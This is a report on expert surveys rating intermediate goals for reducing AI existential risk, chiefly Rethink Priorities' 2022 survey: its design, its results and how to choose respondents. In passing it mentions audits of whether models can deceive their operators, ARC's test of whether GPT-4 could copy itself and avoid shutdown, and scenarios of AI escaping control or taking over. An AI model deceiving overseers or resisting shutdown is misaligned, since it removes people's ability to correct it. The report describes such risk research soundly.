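# Expert surveys on intermediate goals for reducing existential risk from AI: how they are run and how to read them

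## What intermediate goals are and why specialists are asked to rate them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Anyone who wants to reduce that risk has to choose what to work on. "Reduce the risk" is too broad to guide a budget, and a single clause of a law is too narrow to compare with the alternatives until someone explains its purpose. Intermediate goals, such as monitoring the world's largest computing clusters or making war between great powers less likely, fall between the two. Some researchers have tried to compare these goals by asking specialists to rate them. The main example is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The think tank sent a questionnaire covering 53 goals to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 responded.

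Most of the goals fall under AI governance. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser uses that term for the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, inside and outside government, that will shape AI's effects on society. AI alignment is the related technical problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers want. Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which commissioned the 2022 survey and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His grantmaking focused on transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

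### Theories, goals and actions

A theory of victory is a high-level account of how humanity could safely get through the development of very powerful AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024) that the field should start from the end state it wants. The group calls that state existential security, meaning that existential risk is negligible permanently, or at least for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

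Michael Aird, who helped run the 2022 survey and co-led Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, described the leading candidates in a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. States could set up an international regime to monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, much as treaties and inspectors have done for nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies could stop unsafe projects by themselves. The leading AI companies could put safety first and coordinate with one another. A single company could build an AI system that is safe and just capable enough to help end the most dangerous period. Or humanity could get by with many overlapping, imperfect safeguards. Aird added that all of these also need a great deal of alignment research.

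In its questionnaire, Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal", such as reducing the risk of existential accidents, but "less specific and directly actionable than a particular intervention". Its comparison examples from global health and development were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. A donor cannot buy either directly, because someone still has to choose a laboratory, a trial or a school programme. Those choices are actions, the most concrete layer.

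The international monitoring regime shows how the layers connect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that training takes), and would approve and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check compliance by inspecting the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

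Such a rule is of little use to a government that does not know where the chips are, so locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones becomes a goal within the theory of victory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them.

The goal suggests actions. Aird mentioned a know-your-customer rule for chip companies, modelled on the checks banks make before opening an account. The Chip Security Act, a related bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland's *US Congress moves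 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Companies can act too. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would make some cloud providers outside the United States verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

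*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require chip tracking, and periodic on-site audits would be one acceptable way to comply. Two specialists could both rate chip tracking as a top goal and still disagree about whether scheduled audits would catch anyone. The bill also covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it would provide only part of the chip location data that an international regime needs.

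### When a goal helps one theory and harms another

One goal can serve several theories. Chip tracking, for example, would help both a US-led regime and a multilateral one, so someone undecided between the two has more reason to want it. The Chip Security Act reflects the US-led approach, since its purpose is to enforce export limits that smugglers have repeatedly evaded. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Treaty inspectors could still use the same tracking techniques.

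Aird used export controls as an example of a policy that could help bring about one kind of AI regime but hinder another. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Aird thought this was probably good for a US-led regime, because it leaves a larger share of the capacity for AI research in the United States and allied countries. He thought it was probably bad for a multilateral regime, because it was an aggressive step that raised tension with a country whose cooperation the regime would need. But he added that the controls might increase American leverage and so make China more willing to join.

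Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues found the same pattern in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, where they assessed policy objectives under nine "strategic visions", which are close to theories of victory. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looked desirable under almost all nine. A longer American lead over China looked less valuable under visions aimed at preserving an international balance of power.

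Aird's way of handling this comes down to a weighted sum. Give each theory of victory a weight *w* for how much it deserves attention, estimate the effect *e* that a goal would have under that theory (negative if it does harm), and add up the products:

value of the goal = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that tighter export controls score +4 under a US-led regime, −5 under a multilateral one and zero under everything else. A respondent who puts weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on the two regimes arrives at 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5, while one with those weights reversed arrives at 1.2 − 2.5 = −1.3. They agree about every consequence of the policy, but one favours it and the other opposes it. Aird did not expect anyone to carry out the full calculation, and said the numbers would not be very robust if they did. But anyone who rates a goal is doing a rough version of it in their head,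 and the 2022 survey did not ask for a separate rating under each theory.

### Why the right goals are hard to name

Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy mostly did not know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. It had no concrete list of them because its expectations about how they would affect transformative AI were still changing. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring growth and, with it, more cooperative politics, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. In such cases, a funder is unsure both whether a campaign would succeed and whether its success would do good or harm.

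Muehlhauser calls this sign uncertainty, and it matters a lot to funders. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value would drop to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each. The grant would still be better than nothing, but a funder with other uses for the money might well turn it down.

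By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field. He reported very little consensus on which goals were even net positive. The veterans also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years before, perhaps only because there were more veterans and so more views. People had tried to settle these questions in unpublished work, but had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards their conclusions.

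Rethink Priorities said it ran the survey because the field lacked what people in it call strategic clarity. A questionnaire can show which goals most specialists favour and which ones divide them, though it cannot settle whether regulation, for example, helps. That is still more than a reader could learn from a few dozen private conversations. Rethink Priorities hoped the results would widen the range of options people consider, help them judge how much to focus on each, and direct later research to where it was most needed.

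Aird called the exercise a "semi expert survey", to the extent that the field has experts at all. The people on the list had specialised to some degree in existential risk from AI, either as their job or as something they knew a good deal about. But the field was tiny and young. Aird reckoned that his own team of about eight people made up roughly a tenth of it, and he guessed that the median age was around 26. He himself had been teaching school mathematics a little over three years earlier. A semi-expert is a specialist whose expertise nobody has been able to test, because the field is so young and nobody has yet seen a theory of victory succeed or fail.

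### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Surveys about AI risk measure different things, and the results of one are a poor guide to the others. Some measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That figure is relevant to how much to worry, but it doesn't show what to do about the risk.

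Other surveys are used to identify the worst risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, an anonymous survey run in several rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. Its 272 experts judged 24 risks. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10%, with catastrophic defined as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A funder could not set priorities from such a ranking alone, because funding may do little to reduce the worst risk.

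Asking which practices are good, for example whether companies should let outsiders test a model before its release, is another kind of question. Respondents can approve of every practice on a list, since approving of one takes nothing away from another, and still disagree about priorities. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents a set of research objectives that its contributors, AI researchers from across the world, agreed were worth pursuing, but it acknowledges that they did not all agree on how to prioritise them.

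The 2022 survey asked respondents which goals deserve the next unit of money or effort. This report focuses on that question and draws on surveys about likelihood, severity and good practice where they offer lessons about method. The question is harder than it looks because respondents must judge how much difference extra work would make. Aird pointed out that the theory of victory most likely to succeed may need no help, or may matter mainly in futures that were never very dangerous. Timing also affects the answer. He thought an effective treaty less likely than useful coordination among AI companies, but he wanted some people to start on the treaty at once because treaties take years, while company norms can change quickly. Those people could stop if the prospects looked worse after four years.

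## The 2022 Rethink Priorities survey from design to results

Funders can measure the effect of a programme against lead poisoning by having people's blood tested before and after, but there is no similar test for the probability of a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, wrote that for such causes it relies more on setting priorities among intermediate goals and on qualitative comparisons. Its example was bioterrorism, but AI presents the same difficulty, which helps to explain why the organisation commissioned the 2022 survey.

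Open Philanthropy was already paying Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance. It described one contract, worth $612,185, as support for work that might inform its AI policy grants, and it later made a grant of $2,728,319 over two years. The contract's description doesn't mention the survey, so the contract's value doesn't show how much the survey cost.

Rethink Priorities published a short post about the survey on 17 March 2023, with the questions and the number of respondents. The full report has a policy on sharing its contents, and most of what Aird has said publicly about the results comes from his Hear This Idea interview that spring. He spoke partly from memory, and the transcript has obvious errors, so the wording of the rating question and the goals is approximate, as are the figures on disagreement.

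### Who answered, and when

Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. Longtermism is the view that making the long-run future go well is a key moral priority, and much work on existential risk starts from it.

The invitation list went well beyond people with jobs in the field. Aird estimated very roughly that about 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern about existential risk, and about 300 more worked in technical safety. He thought respondents had spent several hours each on average. At three hours each, the total would be about 320 hours of specialists' time.

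Nearly all the answers arrived after the October 2022 export controls, and Aird thought the controls might have been especially prominent in respondents' minds. All the answers came before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to work on existential risk. Aird thought the collapse affected how much money the field could expect and how far anyone should rely on well-meaning people to gain influence and use it well.

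ChatGPT also came out after the survey. Aird was surprised in 2022 by some respondents' interest in advocacy, but thought it would seem much less surprising a few months later, once the public was discussing AI risk. In a comment under the Rethink Priorities post about the report, he wrote that people reading it after ChatGPT's release might notice "odd omissions", and that his team might run a follow-up in a year or two.

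### The plans respondents had in mind

Besides rating goals, respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey described their own theories of victory. Aird drew his five leading candidates partly from these answers and partly from what he had learned elsewhere, and he did not say how many respondents favoured each. The table gives some detail on how each would work and a difficulty he raised.

| Theory of victory | How it would work | Difficulty |
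|---|---|---|
| Multilateral regime | Treaties and international bodies set limits on AI development, monitor it, verify compliance and enforce the rules | Very hard to set up |
| US-led regime | The United States and its allies restrict chip exports, limit the publication of some algorithmic research and watch for unsafe projects, perhaps by satellite | AI chips resemble the parts in laptops and phones, so they are harder to track than nuclear material |
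| Coordination among leading companies | Companies agree on good practice, a standards body adopts it, and governments turn the standard into regulation | Antitrust law might forbid the companies to agree |
| One company ends the most dangerous period | The company builds a safe system with just enough ability to reduce the risk, and puts it to work | More capable systems are more dangerous, and perhaps harder to align |
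| Muddling through | Institutions add many imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, so that a danger that gets past one meets another | Nobody can set out the whole plan in advance |

The plans can overlap. People who discuss the single-company plan often talk about a "pivotal act", and their examples tend to be drastic, such as using tiny robots to melt the world's AI chips. Aird preferred to imagine an AI system that did alignment research or helped people negotiate the multilateral regime.

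Because respondents gave each goal a single rating, the averages don show whether a goal helps one plan but harms another. Aird gave government awareness of AI risk as an example. A US-led regime would need officials who understood the danger, but those officials might undermine the companies' plan by setting rules too early, before anyone knew which practices were good. A high average rating could therefore mean that a goal helps under nearly every plan, or that it helps a great deal under a plan that many respondents favoured. Aird said he could only speculate about which goals served which plans.

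Respondents also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when they expected transformative AI. Both answers could affect a rating, since someone who expects transformative AI within ten years has less reason to support a slow project. Aird told Hear This Idea that a survey he ran with a colleague among people working on AI risk gave a 50% chance by roughly 2042, compared with about 2060 in a large survey of machine-learning researchers. He did not name his own survey, but the description fits this one. For existential risk, he gave only his personal estimate of about 25% over the next hundred years, and he put little weight on it.

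### What a rating means

Aird recalled that the rating question had respondents imagine Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, then say how excited or worried they would be. Respondents rated each of the 53 goals on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The positive answers were "a little", "moderately" and "very" excited.

Respondents rated every goal on the same sum, $25 million or more, which makes the ratings easier to compare. But they did not have to choose between goals, and someone who liked everything on the list could have welcomed more than $1.3 billion of spending. The ratings therefore measure how much people liked each grant, and anyone using the results has to make the trade-offs between grants themselves.

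Naming the funder also mattered, because Aird thought respondents probably regarded Open Philanthropy as fairly sensible. They were to assume that it would pursue the goal as carefully as usual, but not to treat its interest as evidence that the goal was good. A respondent could therefore give a goal +2 and still be alarmed to see a less careful organisation attempt it. Aird thought every goal on the list carried significant and plausible risks.

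Earlier in the interview he had listed ways well-meant work on AI can do harm, and a worried respondent might have had similar ones in mind. Campaigners can get a poor policy adopted a year before a better one is ready, and policies are hard to replace. They can turn AI risk into a partisan issue, after which people argue about it less carefully. They can stress how powerful future AI will be and so persuade an entrepreneur to build it. A training course meant to produce safety researchers may mostly produce engineers who speed up AI development.

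The question was also about money, not careers. Aird understood that regulations made it hard for foreign funders to spend money in India, and he knew of few people there they could fund. An Indian researcher might still do valuable work on a goal even if spending $5 million a year on it would achieve little.

Respondents then judged how robust each rating was, meaning how unlikely it was to change after a fair amount of further research or debate. Robustness is different from agreement among respondents. A hundred people might all rate a goal +1 but admit that one good paper could move them to −1, or they might split evenly between +2 and −2 and all be sure of their answers. Both goals would look uncertain to a funder, but further research would be more promising for the first, because respondents thought it could change their minds.

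### What the authors left off the list

Aird and his co-author wanted fairly concrete goals that a funder could plausibly spend money on, so they left out field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people who work on the problem). They also left out most forecasting work, such as general research into what the future of AI will look like, but kept a couple of goals of that kind.

The survey left out field-building because Aird considered a larger and more expert community so obviously useful, under many theories of victory, that there was less point in asking about it. He admitted that field-building can go wrong, and mentioned that it had brought Bankman-Fried into the effective altruism movement. Funders therefore cannot use the absence of field-building from the top results to judge how specialists would have rated it.

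The authors also dropped most goals that they thought were bad ideas. The number of the 53 goals with positive averages is therefore weak evidence of how good AI governance proposals are in general.

They did keep some goals that they expected to score badly, partly to check that expectation and partly because some people were already pursuing these goals, mistakenly in Aird's opinion. He wanted to be able to show them that most of the community disagreed. He didn't think this would prove them wrong, but he hoped it would make them stop and think.

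This reflects a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, which Aird had explained earlier in the interview. To use invented numbers, if ten people separately consider a harmful action and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When one attempt does as much damage as ten, as with publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, one person's mistake causes the full harm even if the other nine judge correctly. Aird's remedy was for people to talk to one another before acting, and a published rating partly substitutes for that conversation among people who have never met.

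Learning what others think can also encourage people to act. Aird thought some people were holding back from useful projects out of a vague fear that others would object, when a few conversations would have shown that most people approved.

### The goals that came out near the top

Aird named five of the goals that respondents were most excited about on average. He didn't give their scores or say which came first.

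One goal was to improve the security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world. A cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together. Treaty inspectors would need to know where the largest clusters are.

Respondents also favoured more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips. Such features could make the chips harder to hack, and might let an inspector check remotely where a chip is and how it is being used. The two goals are complementary, since chips with these features would make the clusters easier to monitor.

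Two of the five goals concerned the leading AI companies. The first was to convince more people at top companies in democracies that very advanced AI poses massive threats. Such a campaign can backfire if listeners mainly take away that AI will be powerful. Aird worried less about this at the top companies, where people were already fairly aware of the subject, than among government officials or entrepreneurs from other industries.

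The other was to improve coordination among the top few companies. Aird thought this would achieve almost nothing by itself but could help lead to shared standards, because companies that understand one another's views and trust each other a little can begin to agree on good practice. He saw a case for starting with the companies because governments move slowly and struggle to hire experts who can earn far more in industry.

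The last of the five goals was to make conflict between great powers less likely and less intense. A country at war may accept risks it would refuse in peacetime. Aird gave the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists discussed whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. As he remembered the story, they still disagreed about the odds when the project went ahead.

But Aird doubted that this goal offered much leverage, since many people already want to prevent such wars and preventing them is hard. Its high rating may mean that respondents thought $5 million a year could make a real difference. Or they may have rated how much they wanted the goal achieved, which is an easier question to answer.

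Aird listed eight more goals from what he called the "top 15 ish":

- more US or UK government spending on AI safety research, including work on reliability and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models
- publication norms under which AI researchers don't always release everything at once
- better education on AI safety and alignment, mainly at universities and perhaps in secondary schools
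- a better version of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI
- more measurement of AI safety, security, ethics and effects on society
- greater legal liability for AI providers when their products cause harm
- more US or UK government spending on cybersecurity research, which a couple of respondents wanted limited to defence
- more joint research on AI safety between the leading democracies

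These goals vary a lot in size. A single organisation could improve a database in a year or two, while changing liability law would take legislatures and courts. Respondents considered the same sum of money for both, so a small project could score well because the money would pay for much of the work, and a huge one could score well because even slight progress would be valuable.

### What respondents disliked and what they added

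Respondents disliked the goal of increasing US or UK government spending on AI research and development in general. Aird could imagine ways in which such spending might help, but he and his co-author had expected this result. Most of the low-rated goals either seemed to have little to do with existential risk or would speed up AI progress. The contrast with spending on safety research shows that respondents were not simply in favour of governments putting money into AI.

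Respondents could propose their own goals in open questions before and after the list. Part of Aird's audio was lost as he described these proposals, so the published interview picks up partway through his answer. According to the host, more than one respondent proposed each of the goals Aird describes in the rest of that answer.

Support for independent organisations that audit AI was one of them. An auditor could test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as deceive its operators, or whether it is inclined to do so. Auditors could also examine the company, for example by checking whether its board can legally put safety ahead of profit. Aird was pleased that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had since tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

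Other respondents wanted to slow down progress in AI capabilities. Aird thought this goal could be broken into perhaps fifty separate actions, including better information security at AI companies, less investment and new regulation. Respondents also proposed improving policymakers' decisions about AI risk, either by educating current policymakers or by helping informed people get the relevant jobs.

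Another proposal was to run foresight exercises and analyse scenarios for how AI might develop. The survey's list of goals left out most work of that kind, and the open questions partly made up for this. A proposal is weaker evidence than a rating because it shows only that a few people thought of an idea. Nobody asked the other respondents whether they would welcome $25 million of spending on it. Aird also found the proposals vaguer than the listed goals, which makes them harder to compare.

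### How far respondents disagreed

Aird said on Hear This Idea, when asked about disagreement, that he believed the standard deviation of the excitement scores was about 1.3, if he was doing his statistics right. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their average. He described 1.3 as roughly the gap between neutral and a little excited, or between a little and moderately excited, and took this to indicate "an okay amount of consensus".

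A standard deviation of 1.3 means that respondents agreed to some extent. It would have been about 2 if they had picked points on the seven-point scale at random, and 3 if half had answered −3 and half +3.

A goal with a positive average rating can still have opponents. Suppose that, of ten people rating a goal, one gives it +3, three give it +2, three give it +1, one gives it zero and two give it −1. The average is +1 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The specialists could accurately be described as a little excited about this goal, but two of the ten would be worried to see it funded, and a funder would want to know why. Since Aird seems to have given a typical figure for the whole list, some goals must have divided people more than this and others less.

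He suggested looking at the charts in the full report, which show how many people chose each answer. The spread looked fairly large to him. He said there were about 47 charts, although there were 53 goals, so his other spoken figures may also be slightly off. He also guessed that many respondents would have ranked the top goal around twelfth, or the twelfth goal first. The exact order of the leading goals therefore deserves little weight, even apart from any margin of error.

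Aird's impression from outside the survey was that people in the field disagreed more than 1.3 suggests. He thought most would accept that accidents, misuse and wider effects on society could all be serious, but would differ a lot on how serious each was. He expected them to find most of the theories of victory plausible but dismiss one or two as hopeless or reckless.

Average robustness was near the middle of its scale, which ran from very low to very high. The typical respondent was open to changing their mind, though this varied between goals. Respondents were sometimes unsure only because the goal's description was vague. In those cases a clearer description would help, and studying the goal's effects could wait until people agreed on what the goal was.

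Aird suggested different research depending on how respondents answered. If they were excited about a goal and fairly sure of their view, he wanted researchers to work out how to achieve it. If they were divided, he suggested interviewing people on both sides or arranging debates to find the underlying questions they disagreed on. If most people didn't know what to think, he would first try to find out what made the goal so hard to judge.

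### What stood out to Aird

No single result shocked him, partly because he had not made precise predictions beforehand. The enthusiasm for advocacy somewhat surprised him. By advocacy he meant spreading concern about AI risk inside companies and governments more than campaigning among the public. People in the field had long seen advocacy as very risky. He expected that a survey in spring 2023 would have found even more support for it.

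Aird was not surprised that goals involving computing hardware were popular, but he thought it notable. An interviewer asked whether respondents had favoured these goals because chips were in the news. Aird replied that senior people in AI strategy had been just as keen at a small, closed conference in September 2022, a month before the export controls. The controls are therefore unlikely to have created the enthusiasm, but the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking and had become law that August, could still have contributed.

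Aird was also struck by how many goals respondents broadly supported. He felt that for a couple of years people in the field had been too ready to say that nobody could know what to do. He took the results as a mandate to go ahead with some of the popular goals, as long as people did so sensibly and checked their plans with others first.

This seems to conflict with the lack of consensus that Muehlhauser reported in 2021. Opinion may have shifted since, but the survey's design probably explains part of the difference. The authors had removed most of the goals they considered bad, and respondents had to imagine a careful funder, which takes away many of the usual reasons to expect harm. A positive average also requires much less agreement than a consensus. Some people who would welcome a $25 million programme run by Open Philanthropy might still have told Muehlhauser that they did not know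 whether the goal was good in general.

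## Deciding whom to ask when the field is small

Nobody knows exactly how many specialists there are to survey. Aird's figures of 100 people in AI governance and 300 in technical safety were the best estimates he had seen, but he told Hear This Idea that it was "hard to even define the question". One of his hosts put the field at about 200 people, while Aird called his own team a tenth of the field, which implies a total of 80. Aird said more than 400 people were doing relevant work if motive was ignored, but he thought motive made some difference to which actions people focused on.

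If the figure of 100 is right, at least 129 of the people invited to the 2022 survey came from outside professional AI governance, and the authors had to decide how far beyond that field to send invitations.

### Counting the field

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, and that policy, governance and advocacy had about 500 more. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For organisations with broader interests, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. Staff numbers were growing by about 21% a year in technical work and 30% in policy, governance and advocacy. At those rates, the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by autumn 2026.

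The same author counted 100 people outside technical work in 2022. If the field had grown 30% a year to reach 500 in 2025, it would have had roughly 230 people in 2022, more than twice that count. Much of the apparent growth therefore probably comes from including more kinds of organisation. For example, the 2025 list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, many of whom may have joined for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

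Readers who knew the organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group listed with 10 people, put the number at about 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where the table has 30. One version of the table also lists the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

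A more basic objection was that the author had counted only staff at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Many academics study the same problems without using the label, and the critic thought that several Chinese groups were missing too. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page from EA Crux Project, cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at large companies and universities.

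A survey author could once have tried to invite nearly everyone in the field, but it has grown enough that authors now have to choose. In 2022, 229 invitations could have reached more than half of a field of 400. The same number would reach about a fifth of a field of 1,100 and less than a tenth of a field of 3,000.

### Why the author decides who counts

Specialists in existential risk from AI need no licence or particular degree, and no professional body keeps a list of them, so a survey can't start from an official register as a survey of surgeons can. The closest substitute may be Google Scholar, where researchers can add the tag "AI governance" to their profiles. About 45 had done so in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025. But anyone can add the tag, including people who study only privacy or copyright, and many specialists have no profile.

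Anyone surveying specialists first has to decide who counts as one. Rethink Priorities invited people it had reason to think were knowledgeable. This is a sensible rule, but two researchers applying it separately would produce different lists because they would know different people. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this: 47% of the 229 people invited in 2022 responded, but even if all of them had, the results would still have left out everyone the organizers hadn't thought of.

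### Ways of building the list

One approach is to choose organisations and invite their staff. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran *New Survey* to find out which safety practices experts supported. GovAI invited 92 leading experts at universities, civil society groups and companies trying to build AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Of the 51 who answered, 33 let GovAI publish their names, so readers can judge what kind of expert took part.

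Lists based on employers tend to miss independent researchers, people between jobs and civil servants who deal with AI as one duty among many. They also include people who work at relevant organisations but on other topics. Inviting every employee gives a research centre with 40 staff forty times the weight of a one-person watchdog, even though colleagues who talk every day may hold similar opinions. Sending each organisation one invitation instead gives the watchdog's founder as much weight as the whole research centre.

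Surveys can select experts by their publications, which outsiders can check. The large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. But this rule selects for skill at building AI, and people with that skill may never have studied the risk or may reject the idea. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts often meet research on catastrophic risk with scepticism. Their doubts are useful evidence about whether the risk is real, but less useful for comparing two ways of reducing it.

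Restricting the rule to publications about AI risk would remove many of those people, but it would also remove specialists who don't publish. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) relied on 17 interviews because, its author explained, many ideas in the field exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Muehlhauser likewise described veterans who had argued about strategy in unpublished papers. A list drawn from publications would also favour academics, who need to publish, over officials and company staff, who may not be allowed to.

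Nomination can reach people who don't publish. The survey described in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* went directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI, suggested most of the latter. The survey also went to five more groups, including DeepMind and OpenAI, through a representative at each. The representatives were to forward it to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them. An insider can apply that rule better than an outsider, though each insider may interpret "a lot" differently. A survey's author also can't calculate a response rate unless the representatives report how many people they forwarded it to.

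The main weakness of nomination is that it favours people with many contacts. Suppose, for illustration, that each nominator has a 20% chance of naming any given specialist they know. Someone who knows ten nominators then has about an 89% chance of getting onto the list (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while someone equally expert who knows only one has a 20% chance. Newcomers, people outside the main cities and people who have fallen out with the field's leading figures are more likely to know few nominators.

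Inviting everyone who attends an event is the easiest method, since the organisers already have a contact list. But they chose those people for another purpose, such as having a productive meeting, and the survey sample reflects that purpose. It misses people who could not travel or who reject the event's premise, and it over-represents those who go to many such meetings.

Researchers can reduce these problems by combining methods, and they can compare the resulting lists to estimate roughly how many people are on none of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. If a researcher finds 120 people through employers and 100 through nominations, and 60 are on both lists, the estimated size of the field is 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200. The two lists contain 160 different people, so about 40 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that people on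 one list are no more likely than others to be on the other, and well-known people tend to be on both.

### People who know half the subject

To rate an intermediate goal, a respondent has to judge how much achieving it would reduce the risk and how far money would help achieve it. Few people can judge both well. On Hear This Idea, Aird called himself a generalist who knew a little about a lot of things. He said he was uncertain about AI risk partly because he had no detailed sense of how the US government chooses what to work on. He thought three years in a relevant agency would have helped.

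Aird also thought that for any particular goal in the survey, at least 30 people outside the field, and probably many more, knew much more about it than he did. An experienced product liability lawyer could say whether courts would hold an AI company responsible for a user's crime. But the lawyer may never have considered how an AI system could escape its developer's control, and so may have no opinion on whether more liability would prevent it. Aird's team often consulted such experts, but he didn't expect them to pursue the goals in the way he wanted without some involvement from people focused on existential risk.

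A recent survey gives an idea of the answers that inviting policy experts would produce. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, collected responses between April and July 2026. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes the respondents as the people responsible for national security. They included staff from the FBI and from the parts of the Commerce Department that handle export controls and technical standards. The threat to the United States they chose most often was the misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72% put in their top three, followed by automated disinformation.

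National security staff would probably know better than most AI safety researchers whether a chip-tracking rule could work. But someone who sees AI mainly as a weapon in an adversary's hands might want the United States to build powerful systems faster, which most of the 2022 respondents would have considered dangerous. Aird wanted officials to understand that AI could harm whoever built it, and that the danger did not depend only on who was in charge. If a survey included only national security staff, they might therefore give good answers about what is feasible but poor ones about what is worth doing.

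A survey can invite both technical and policy researchers as long as it keeps their answers separate. The survey of MIRI, OpenAI and other organizations asked respondents to tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research, and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. An author can then report when people with policy experience think a goal is hopeless but technical researchers strongly support it. An average across both groups would suggest mild support and hide the reason for doubt.

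### The survey before the 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement. Its organisers described attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" on existential risk and AI safety. They surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

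The survey partly overlapped with the 2022 one, but it asked about broad areas of work. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", put more or fewer resources into each area, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the most support. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future good as well as to ensure that humanity survives, averaged +0.51.

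Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that much of the field formed around, averaged −0.14. Opinions varied with when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

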